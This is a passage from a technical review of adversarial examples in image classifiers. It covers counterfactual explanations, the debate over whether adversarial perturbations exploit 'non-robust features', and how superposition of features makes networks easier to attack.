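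$$\big(M(x') - T\big)^2 + \lambda' \sum_{l} \big\| C^{(l)}(x') - C^{(l)}(x) \big\|_2^2 + \lambda \,\| x' - x \|_2^2$$

The margin $M$ is the score of the original label minus the highest score of any other label. The target $T$ is negative, so the first term pushes the image into another class. $C^{(l)}$ is the response of layer $l$. Without the middle term, the objective would be that of an ordinary adversarial attack.

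The perturbations remained invisible but were concentrated on the object instead of covering the whole picture. Elliott and colleagues blurred the squared changes into a heatmap and compared it with heatmaps from other methods. The comparison used the insertion and deletion tests and checked whether a box drawn around the highlighted area matches the object and whether the highest-scoring point lies on the object.

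| Test | Without the penalty | With the penalty | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box misses the object (lower is better) | 46% | 43% | 44% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Insertion, blurred maps (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Point lies on the object (higher is better) | 81.2% | 85.1% | 88.0% |

The penalty helped on every test, though the gain in drawing boxes was small. The maps also faded when Elliott and colleagues randomised the network's weights, as good maps should. Some maps failed, including one for a tricycle that highlighted the children next to it.

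The method mostly recovers a location. It can show that changing the bird's pixels is the easiest way to remove the label "bird", but the change to those pixels is still unreadable. The tests also used ordinary photographs, where the object is the expected answer. On an attacked image of a panda, a map of the panda would not identify the cause. Elliott and colleagues attribute the remaining invisibility to many small changes adding up, which the penalty does not prevent. The toy classifier is an extreme case because it has no intermediate layers to penalise.

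### Counterfactuals from image generators

Most recent work restricts the search to realistic pictures by using a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. According to *FiRe* (2026), DiME steers this process with the classifier's gradients, while ACE starts with an adversarial attack and uses a diffusion model to make the changes more meaningful. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) also combines an attack with a diffusion model. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to confine the changes to selected regions.

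Counterfactual explanations made with a generator can still be adversarial examples. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, trained a generator to turn a classifier's internal features back into images. When they added the usual penalty for moving away from the original image, the generator learned to add invisible noise that changed the label. They had to replace the penalty with one that keeps distances between images proportional to distances between their features.

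In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) measured how often counterfactuals are adversarial examples. They trained a second network to imitate the classifier, starting from different random weights, and checked whether counterfactuals that changed the classifier's label also changed the second network's. If the second network's label stayed the same, the counterfactual probably exploited a quirk of the classifier's particular weights. SCE is their method, and FastDiME is a faster version of DiME.

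| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 98.0% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% |
| Blond or not | 80.4% | 64.1% | 52.3% | 97.8% |
| Smiling or not, with a misleading tag in the corner | 55.9% | 12.4% | 14.8% | 100.0% |
| Benign or malignant tissue | 29.2% | 44.6% | 60.0% | 100.0% |

Restricting the search to realistic images helped. When Bender and colleagues removed the diffusion model from SCE, its rate on synthetic pictures of squares fell from 96% to 41%. But the low rates for the other methods show that a diffusion model is not enough by itself. SCE searches on a smoothed imitation of the classifier, which resembles the test, so its high rates should be treated with some caution. A change that passes the test can also still be adversarial, since many adversarial changes transfer between networks.

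When the method works, the explanation can be very easy to understand. For example, SCE could change the label "blond" by darkening the hair or by making the face look more masculine. The second change suggests that the classifier had partly learned to recognise women.

Other methods change one concept at a time. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, let users switch concepts on and off while a diffusion model generates the picture. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, change one component of a large vision model's representation, turn the result back into a picture, and keep the components whose pictures change the real classifier's label. One classifier of freight and passenger cars relied on a component that an automatic tool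 had named "tracks", but the pictures showed that it stood for a central view down a receding track. The result is close to the counterfactual Browne and Swift hoped for.

### What a realistic counterfactual explains

Realistic counterfactuals create a problem for anyone auditing a model. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, point out that using a generator means explaining one black box with another. In their tests on brain scans and skin lesions, one generator turned different images into counterfactuals that looked much alike. The generator may have learned a shortcut of its own, perhaps made worse by a shortcut in the classifier, but an auditor cannot tell from the pictures alone whether the classifier is also at fault.

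Their alternative needs no generator. It finds the most similar image that the classifier labels as diseased, identifies a minimal set of pixels sufficient for that label, and moves a small patch of the healthy-labelled image towards those pixel values until the label changes. On the brain scans, this succeeded for 85% of images while staying within a distance limit that the generators rarely met. The result may look medically wrong, but Kelly and colleagues want to see such results because a classifier that reports a tumour after a meaningless change is faulty.

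*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) presents a method that produces plausible counterfactuals only when the model itself has learned plausible patterns. A plausible counterfactual could be misleading if the model also responds to implausible images.

In the snow and shovel example, a realistic counterfactual explains the original error. Removing the snow changes the label, which gives the debugger a cause to test on other winter scenes. For the panda, however, a generator might remove the perturbation and return a picture that looks the same, which leaves the debugger no closer to an explanation. Or it might make the fur more strongly black and white until the label returns to "panda". That would correctly show what the classifier responds to, but it wouldn't explain the error, because the fur had not changed when the error appeared.

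Requiring counterfactuals to be realistic can hide a classifier's vulnerability to adversarial examples. Suppose two classifiers agree on every realistic image, but only one mistakes an adversarially perturbed photograph of a panda for a gibbon. Starting from the original photograph, the nearest realistic image with a different label is the same for both, so a realistic counterfactual for that photograph cannot show which classifier has the fault.

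## Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

Explanations of the panda image keep ending in noise. The explanation methods may have failed, or the network may have responded to nothing in particular, but the noise may also be the correct answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that ordinary images contain faint patterns that predict the label well, that networks learn these patterns because they improve accuracy, and that adversarial perturbations reverse them. On this view, the signs of the network's weights come from the data, whereas the linear account describes how thousands of tiny changes add up but not why the weights have those signs.

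### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues call any function $f$ that turns an image into a number a feature, whether or not a network uses it. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they shift and scale each feature so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

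$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, again on average over the data, if it still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation $\delta$ that the attacker is allowed:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \geq 0$, so an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class.

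Suppose a data set contains grey pictures of 100 by 100 pixels that show white cats ($+1$) or black dogs ($-1$). The average brightness is about 0.6 for cats and 0.4 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each class. The pixels are divided into 5,000 neighbouring pairs. In each pair, one particular pixel is on average 0.01 brighter than its partner in cat pictures and 0.01 darker in dog pictures. Single pixels vary by 0.2 for other reasons, so nobody can see this difference. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.01.

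| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Brightness difference in one pair | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Average difference over all 5,000 pairs | 0.93 | −0.93 |

A classifier that used only the pairs would be right on 99.4% of ordinary pictures, compared with 97.7% for one that used only brightness. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so nothing in it favors the feature that people can see. The attack changes each difference by 0.02, which turns the typical cat value of +0.01 into the typical dog value of −0.01, but a person still sees a white cat.

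### A training set with the non-robust features removed

Nobody can list the non-robust features of real photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network to filter them out:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially on CIFAR-10, so that it relies mainly on robust features.
2. For each training image, record the network's activations in the last layer before the logits.
3. Take an unrelated training image and change it by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same activations.
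4. Give the result the label of the image from step 2.
5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way.

Anything left of the unrelated image in step 3 has no connection with the label, so in principle only the robust network's features still help predict it. As a control, the team also built a set using an ordinary network in step 1. The attack budgets below are Euclidean lengths. A length of 0.5, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each value by about 2.3 brightness steps.

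| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, set built with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, set built with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The third network resisted many attacks, although nothing in its training was designed for that and only its images were different. So the vulnerability depends at least partly on the data, and a debugger who looks only at the network's design will miss part of the cause. The large gap between the second and third rows is harder to explain, and critics later emphasized it.

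### Learning from images that all look mislabelled

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary images:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and perturb the image, within a Euclidean budget of 0.5, until the network outputs that class.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

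To a person, the labels in the new training set make no sense. A picture of a bird, for example, might be labelled "cat". In one version, the team chose the labels at random, so they were unrelated to what the images visibly showed. In the other, the team gave each class the label of the next class in the list, so every bird was labelled "cat". A network that learned what people see from this second version would also call the birds in the test set cats, and would score close to zero.

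| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the network in the last row gave the correct label to 43.7% of the test images and the "next class" label to only 16.2%, so it had learned more from the invisible patterns than from the visible birds. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the result reversed, with 5.8% of the test images given the correct label and 65.5% given the "next class" label.

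If these patterns belong to the data, separately trained networks should learn many of the same ones, which would explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the "next class" images. The better a design then did on ordinary test images, the more often adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50 also fooled networks of that design.

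Medical images seem to contain such patterns too. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label version of the experiment on five collections of small medical images. The new networks reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on pneumonia images, where guessing gives 50%. Adversarial training, which discourages networks from using non-robust features, lowered accuracy on the tissue slides from 89% to 76%. But on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded slides, the adversarially trained network scored 46%, against 25% for the network trained normally. A hospital that removed the unreadable patterns would therefore lose accuracy on images like those in training and gain it on degraded ones. Mouton and colleagues point out that nobody knows which kind of accuracy clinicians would prefer.

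### A true answer that nobody can recognise

Ilyas and colleagues conclude from this that no explanation of a model can be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the model relies on non-robust features. The problem is in what the model learned, so readable explanations require a change in training, not a better explanation method.

In the cats and dogs example, the faithful explanation of an error is a list of 5,000 pixel pairs and the direction in which each was reversed. A program could check this list on new pictures, but a human debugger could not see the pattern in any of them. Ilyas and colleagues add that some methods make explanations more readable by building in expectations of what they should look like, and that these methods hide features the model uses. A smooth heatmap of the cat's face, for example, would hide the pixel pairs.

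The argument has a gap, because the definition of a non-robust feature depends on a perturbation budget and not on whether people can understand the feature. A slight tint over a whole picture could be non-robust and still easy to name. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives a plausible example. An attack that makes a model classify a dog as a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. If a debugger could discover that, "more blue" would be a good explanation of the misclassification.

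### Errors without a reusable pattern

Nakkiran's main objection is that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern at all. His article belongs to a discussion of the paper that the online journal *Distill* published in August 2019, with replies from the original team. He trained ten more networks $f_i$ of the same design as the target network $f$, from different random starting weights. He then searched for a perturbation that pushes $f$ towards the target class $t$ while the other ten keep the correct label $y$, by minimising

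$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\,[\,L(f_i, x, y)\,]$$

A pattern that is really in the data should affect all the networks, so this search avoids it. He compared the result with projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10, using a budget of 8/255, and then repeated the "next class" experiment with both kinds of image.

| | Projected gradient descent | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
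| Fools a newly trained network with the same label | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network trained on the images: correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New network trained on the images: "next class" labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fool one network, but a second network trained on the perturbed images learns nothing about ordinary ones. He also built a classification problem that contains no fragile pattern. Each image is all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to +1. But when a network trained on 10,000 such images until it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change its answer on almost every test image. When Nakkiran stopped the training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

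The original team, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, accepted these results in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They write that they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features, and claim that fixing the bugs would not be enough, since the useful features would remain. They also note that Nakkiran's images do not transfer to other models, and that training on them does not help a model classify ordinary images, which fits the link they had found between the two properties.

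The reply's claim that a network trained on the "next class" images prefers the invisible patterns to the visible ones is weaker. The 43.7% against 16.2% suggests such a preference, but it reversed in Nakkiran's repetition with projected gradient descent, to 23.7% against 40.4%. With a Euclidean budget, the result favoured the invisible patterns again, by 33.2% to 27.3%. The invisible patterns are clearly useful, but whether a network prefers them depends on the attack and the set-up.

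A debugger with one adversarial image needs to know which kind of error it is. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, offer a measure. They train four more networks of the same design and compare their average output $\tilde{f}$ on the clean and the adversarial image:

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde{f}(x)\,\|\,\tilde{f}(x+\delta)\big)}{\rho}$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of probabilities, and $\rho$ is its average value for pairs of clean images from the two classes involved. A score of 1 means the attack changes the other networks' outputs as much as replacing a clean image of one class with a clean image of the other. A score near 0 means their outputs hardly change and the error is specific to the attacked network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug. The table shows the share of successful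 attacks on CIFAR-10 that score below 0.1. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
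| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Very weak attacks on an ordinary network mostly exploit bugs, while attacks at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 almost never do. This supports Ilyas and colleagues' account of the attacks that researchers usually study. Sharpness-aware minimisation removed many of the bugs but did not change the size of the perturbation needed to reverse the shared patterns, so the two weaknesses need different repairs.

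A test that takes less work may also separate the two kinds of adversarial image. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to both. This returned 86% of the images made with Nakkiran's method to their original label, but only 4.5% of the ordinary adversarial images, 95% of which kept the wrong label. However, the attacked network had seen the same kinds of change in training, and the test might not work as well on a network that hadn't.

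### Leaks, copies and contaminated features

A different objection applies to the random-label version of the experiment. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. Assigning labels at random removes the feature's correlation with them, but the attack creates a weak new one by raising the feature by 0.1 in every picture labelled "cat" and lowering it by 0.1 in every picture labelled "dog". A network could learn to recognise cats from this weak correlation, even though the feature is one people can see.

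In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the effect by training a linear classifier on the random-label images using only ten provably robust features. It classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, where guessing gives 10%. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so the leak could explain a larger part of it than he suggests, and a more powerful classifier might find more. Ilyas and colleagues designed the "next class" version partly to rule out leaks, and it does, because the same test gave only 6.8%, worse than guessing. Mouton and colleagues used only random labels, so part of their medical result may come from leaked robust features.

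Another contributor to the discussion, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network merely copies the old one through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues answer that networks of a different design also learn from the images, so the new network cannot be copying weights. It copies the old network's features, as they claim, and it works on ordinary images only because those features work on them too.

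Goh's second article, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), asks what such features could look like. For a linear feature with weights $a$, the usefulness under attack splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right] = \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] - \epsilon\, \frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The first term is ordinary usefulness. The second is the damage an attacker can do. Here $\|a\|_*$ is the largest change a perturbation of size 1 can cause, and $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the feature's standard deviation on the data. Goh computed both terms for the main directions of variation in pictures of frogs and trucks. The directions with fine detail were less robust and less useful, and none was both useful and non-robust.

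But he could construct such features in two ways. One is to add up many weak and fragile features, like the 5,000 pixel pairs above, each almost useless alone. The other is to contaminate a robust feature with a fragile one that is unrelated to the label. In the cat and dog pictures, one could take the average brightness and add ten times the average difference over a different set of 5,000 pairs, one unrelated to the label. The mixture has a usefulness of 0.84, which falls to −0.84 under attack. It counts as a useful, non-robust feature, but all of its usefulness comes from brightness.

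The difference matters to a debugger because a sum of weak patterns is hard to describe, while a contaminated feature has a plain description ("brightness") plus a fault that one would want to remove. The definition covers both, and Nakkiran goes further and calls it vacuous, since every data distribution has non-robust features in this sense. Engstrom and colleagues concede the flaw but reply that the "next class" experiment rules out contamination as the explanation. An attack on a contaminated feature would reverse only the useless part, so the brightness would be paired with the wrong label in training. The new network would then fail on ordinary images, but it did not.

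### Features that depend on how the network learned

All of these networks learned from labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether the patterns are of any use to networks that learn without labels. They used the filtering procedure to build CIFAR-10 sets with only robust or only non-robust features and trained networks on them in three other ways:

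- Contrastive learning, in which the network learns to give altered copies of one image similar representations.
- Masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden patches.
- Diffusion, in which it removes noise.

They then trained a linear classifier on each network's representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with the original images. The worst ratio across training methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust features. With ten classes, guessing would give a ratio between 0.1 and 0.2. Adversarial examples also transferred well between network designs trained with labels but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts peculiar to one way of training, like the meaningless pattern an attacker can plant in training data to trigger a label.

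This weakens the claim that the patterns belong to the data, but it helps the debugger less, because a shortcut peculiar to learning from labels is still the cause of any error it produces in a network trained that way. The same point also limits what Crawford and colleagues' measure can show. Their comparison networks all had the same design and training, so a shortcut shared by all of them would count as a feature of the data.

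Li and colleagues also question the first experiment. A network trained on the filtered, robust set kept only about 12% accuracy against a stronger attack that could change each value by up to 4/255. Part of that drop comes from the larger budget, because changing every value by 4/255 gives a Euclidean length of 0.87, compared with the original limit of 0.5. At 0.5, the stronger attack left 18.9% accuracy, not far below the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported.

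Crawford and colleagues confirm the weakness. At 8/255, their adversarially trained network classified 61.6% of images correctly, while a network trained in the ordinary way on the filtered set classified 2.0% correctly. Fewer than 10% of the successful attacks on the network trained on the filtered set were bugs by their measure, so it must have learned non-robust features again from images that were supposed to contain none. They argue that a robust feature is often made up of many fragile ones, and that ordinary training picks out the fragile parts. If they are right, cleaning the data would not be enough to make a network explainable.

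### Parts of visible things

If robust features are composed of non-robust ones, the non-robust ones may not be so foreign to people. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguish non-robust features that respond to statistical accidents in the data from those that respond to small parts of something recognisable, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. To test whether networks learn the second kind, they combined the two experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained networks on the images that look mislabelled, where only non-robust features were useful, and tested them on filtered images, where only robust features should be useful. If robust and non-robust features had nothing in common, the networks could do no better than guess.

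With random labels, the networks scored between 21% and 23% on filtered CIFAR-10 images, where guessing gives 10%. With "next class" labels, which exclude leaks, they scored between 11% and 14%. On nine classes of ImageNet photographs, the corresponding figure was 22% to 24%, where guessing gives 11%. The margins are small, especially on CIFAR-10. But the visible features pull the "next class" networks towards the wrong answer, so the networks have to overcome that pull to score above chance.

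This is the most hopeful finding for a human debugger. A perturbation that looks like noise may have changed the texture of a nose, and a person could name that change if a method made it visible.

### Patterns that work in only one picture

Non-robust features may also cause errors on unaltered photographs. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.0% of them, presumably because it used non-robust features. Only the adversarially trained network was right on another 4.3%, and Zhang and colleagues believe that fine patterns in those photographs, which they call natural jammers, mislead the ordinary network.

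The ordinary network got 31.8% of the misclassified pictures right once their finest detail was removed. Transplanting the fine detail of such a picture onto one that both networks had classified correctly made the ordinary network give the old wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, barely more than the 0.1% expected by chance with 1,000 classes. The fine detail misleads the network only in combination with the picture it came from.

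That would make debugging harder, because nobody could check such a cause on other pictures. However, these pictures were selected because the ordinary network got them wrong, and many were probably borderline cases. Almost any change would correct the label on some of those. Consistent with this, cropping 2% from the edge corrected about a third of the errors but introduced about as many new ones, so the total hardly changed.

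### Signal, noise and artefact

The dispute so far has been about whether the patterns are real properties of the images or mistakes by the network. The philosopher Buckner (2020) argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that some may instead be artefacts, a category familiar to scientists who process signals. Artefacts come from the interaction between the thing measured and the method of measuring it. An artefact can reliably indicate something real without being a property of it.

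His example from signal processing is the Gibbs phenomenon. An engineer can approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves of different frequencies. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots the new value. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, but anyone who read the signal's strength from it would get a value the signal never reaches.

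A non-robust feature could likewise be an artefact, one that predicts "panda" on ordinary photographs because of how a certain kind of network processes pictures of pandas, without being a property of pandas. The high accuracy on ordinary images in the mislabelling experiment does not settle whether this is so, since an artefact would also produce it.

Buckner allows that some patterns people cannot see may be real properties rather than artefacts, and he suggests that networks' success at predicting how proteins fold may depend on such properties. Many birds similarly see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people, because they have an extra type of colour receptor, and those contrasts matter to their mating displays. He also mentions experiments in which people guessed the labels machines gave to meaningless-looking images more often than chance, so people can detect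 at least some of these patterns.

To test whether a feature is an artefact, Buckner recommends looking for it with different methods, as sociologists do when they cannot fully trust any one survey. The evidence from this test is mixed. The patterns Ilyas and colleagues found survive a change of network design, which counts against their being artefacts. But Li and colleagues found that they mostly do not survive a change of training method, which suggests that they are artefacts. Buckner also wants researchers to trace each kind of artefact to its origin in the network. They have traced the checkerboard patterns in some generated images to the step size of one operation, and could then correct them. One possible origin of non-robust features is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

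## Interference between features inside the network

Each layer of a network turns the image into a list of numbers, called activations. One can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Much recent research assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the more strongly an image shows the feature, the further its point lies in that direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can store more features than a layer has dimensions if the directions overlap. They also found that this overlap makes the networks easier to attack.

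"Feature" has a narrower meaning here than it had for Ilyas and colleagues, who counted any function of the image as a feature. Elhage and colleagues mostly mean a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron. They deliberately allow for properties that people don't understand.

### More features than dimensions

Suppose feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length 1 and an activation $a_i$. The layer holds the sum $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, and the next layer reads feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto $v_j$:

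$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, (v_j^\top v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The rest is interference, the false activation that other features cause because their directions overlap with $v_j$. The overlap $v_j^\top v_i$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is zero at a right angle and negative beyond that.

A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $d$. A network can therefore store far more than $d$ features with only a little interference between them, which is called superposition. This works because most features are absent from most inputs, so few interfere at any one time.

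Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove small amounts of interference, but an attacker can combine features in ways that ordinary inputs never do.

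Directions inside image classifiers often have to overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that ResNet-18 computes the logits of 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 numbers.

### Five classes in a plane

The pentagon is small enough that we can work out an attack by hand. The example network has five classes, numbered 0 to 4: panda, gibbon, bus, piano and teapot. Its input is five numbers, the evidence for each class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network maps the five numbers to a plane, where the class directions lie 72 degrees apart, and reads each class's logit along that class's direction. Neighbouring classes overlap by 0.31 and all other pairs by −0.81.

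Stevinson and colleagues derive the best perturbation for networks of this kind. If the matrix $W_e$ maps the input to the layer, a perturbation $\delta$ moves the layer's point by $W_e \delta$. The gibbon logit then gains on the panda logit by $(v_1 - v_0)^\top W_e \delta$. For a perturbation of fixed Euclidean length, this gain is largest when

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (v_1 - v_0)$$

In the pentagon, the evidence for class $i$ therefore changes in proportion to $\cos(72^\circ (i-1)) - \cos(72^\circ i)$. For the step shown in the table, each change is 0.1 times this value.

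| Class | Best change, in proportion | Evidence before | Evidence after | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, panda | −0.69 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 1, gibbon | +0.69 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 2, bus | +1.12 | 0.2 | 0.31 | −0.52 | −0.24 |
| 3, piano | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
| 4, teapot | −1.12 | 0.2 | 0.09 | −0.08 | −0.36 |

The network classifies the image as a gibbon, even though the panda still has by far the most evidence. The largest changes are to the bus and teapot evidence, and they account for 72% of the shift between the two logits. The attacker adds bus evidence because each unit raises the gibbon logit by 0.31 and lowers the panda logit by 0.81, and removes teapot evidence because it has the opposite effect. Restoring only these two values to 0.2 changes the classification back to panda.

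With five dimensions, the network could put all five directions at right angles to each other, and each logit would equal the evidence for its class. An attacker could then make the network answer "gibbon" only by making the evidence for gibbon stronger than the evidence for panda, and "gibbon" would then be the right answer.

### A correct list that reads as nonsense

Suppose a tool correctly shows the debugger that the network answered "gibbon" mainly because the input contained slightly more of the bus feature and slightly less of the teapot feature. A person can understand these features, unlike the heatmaps and noise in the earlier sections. Most people would still conclude that the tool is broken, because buses have nothing to do with gibbons. The bus feature affects the "gibbon" answer only because of the angle between their directions in this network.

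Another network may use different angles. Stevinson and colleagues compare two networks that each store three classes in a plane, with the first two classes at right angles. In one network, the third class's direction lies halfway between them, and the best attack from the first class to the second does not change the third. In the other, the third direction is turned 90 degrees from that position, and the same attack changes the third class 1.4 times as much as either of the others. A correct explanation of the attack on one network is therefore wrong for the other.

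In a real layer, the list would be much longer. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.04. Suppose an attack changes 2,000 features by 0.01 each, and each feature overlaps with "gibbon" by 0.04. If every change pushes the reading for "gibbon" up, the reading rises by $2{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.04 = 0.8$. This is the same sum as in the toy classifier, with features in place of pixels.

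Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that perturbations look like noise because of this interference. The attack changes many features that are connected to the target only by their overlapping directions. Each feature might still be meaningful by itself, which would fit the finding of Springer and colleagues that some non-robust features are small parts of recognisable things.

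### Experiments on toy networks

Elhage and colleagues attacked their small networks with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They add that more data may not help, because superposition can be the best strategy for a narrow network even with unlimited data. They were "hesitant to speculate" about adversarial examples in practice.

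Their experiment controlled superposition by making features rarer, which is a confounder because it also changes the inputs under attack. Gorton and Lewis repeated it with 100 features in 20 dimensions and argue that this change should reduce vulnerability rather than increase it, since rarer features leave fewer ReLUs open to an attack. They then tested whether adversarial training reduces superposition. It reduced the number of features per dimension and, in the pair of networks they compared, roughly halved the average overlap.

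The amount of superposition did not fully explain vulnerability, though. Vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are more robust than others.

Stevinson and colleagues used a task like the five-class example, in which the true answer is known even after an attack. They compared their formula with the perturbations that projected gradient descent found. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random directions. High similarity is expected, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two logits, and the attack follows gradients. A search that used no gradients still reached 0.55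 in the largest network.

Their other experiments are better evidence that overlap causes the errors:

- When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions ended up at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.
- With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 75.8% for four classes to 11.1% for eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 87.2% for ten classes to 33.5% for twenty.
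- When they forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes left its evidence alone.

The errors in this task come from how the network stores evidence. They can't come from faint patterns in the data, because the label depends only on which class has the most evidence. Superposition therefore gives a different answer from Ilyas and colleagues to the debugger's third question, why the model relies on a property. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the network uses a pattern because it predicts the label. In this task, the bus evidence affects the gibbon logit only because the layer has too few dimensions to store each class's evidence separately.

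The same account can explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks tend to arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere little, and strong correlations in the data therefore leave few possible arrangements. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights and tested each network's adversarial examples on the others. The attacks transferred 5% of the time when the inputs were independent, 33% when the inputs occurred in pairs, and 98% when correlations linked all the classes in a ring. Two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best perturbation, because rotation preserves the angles between features.

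### Tests on image classifiers

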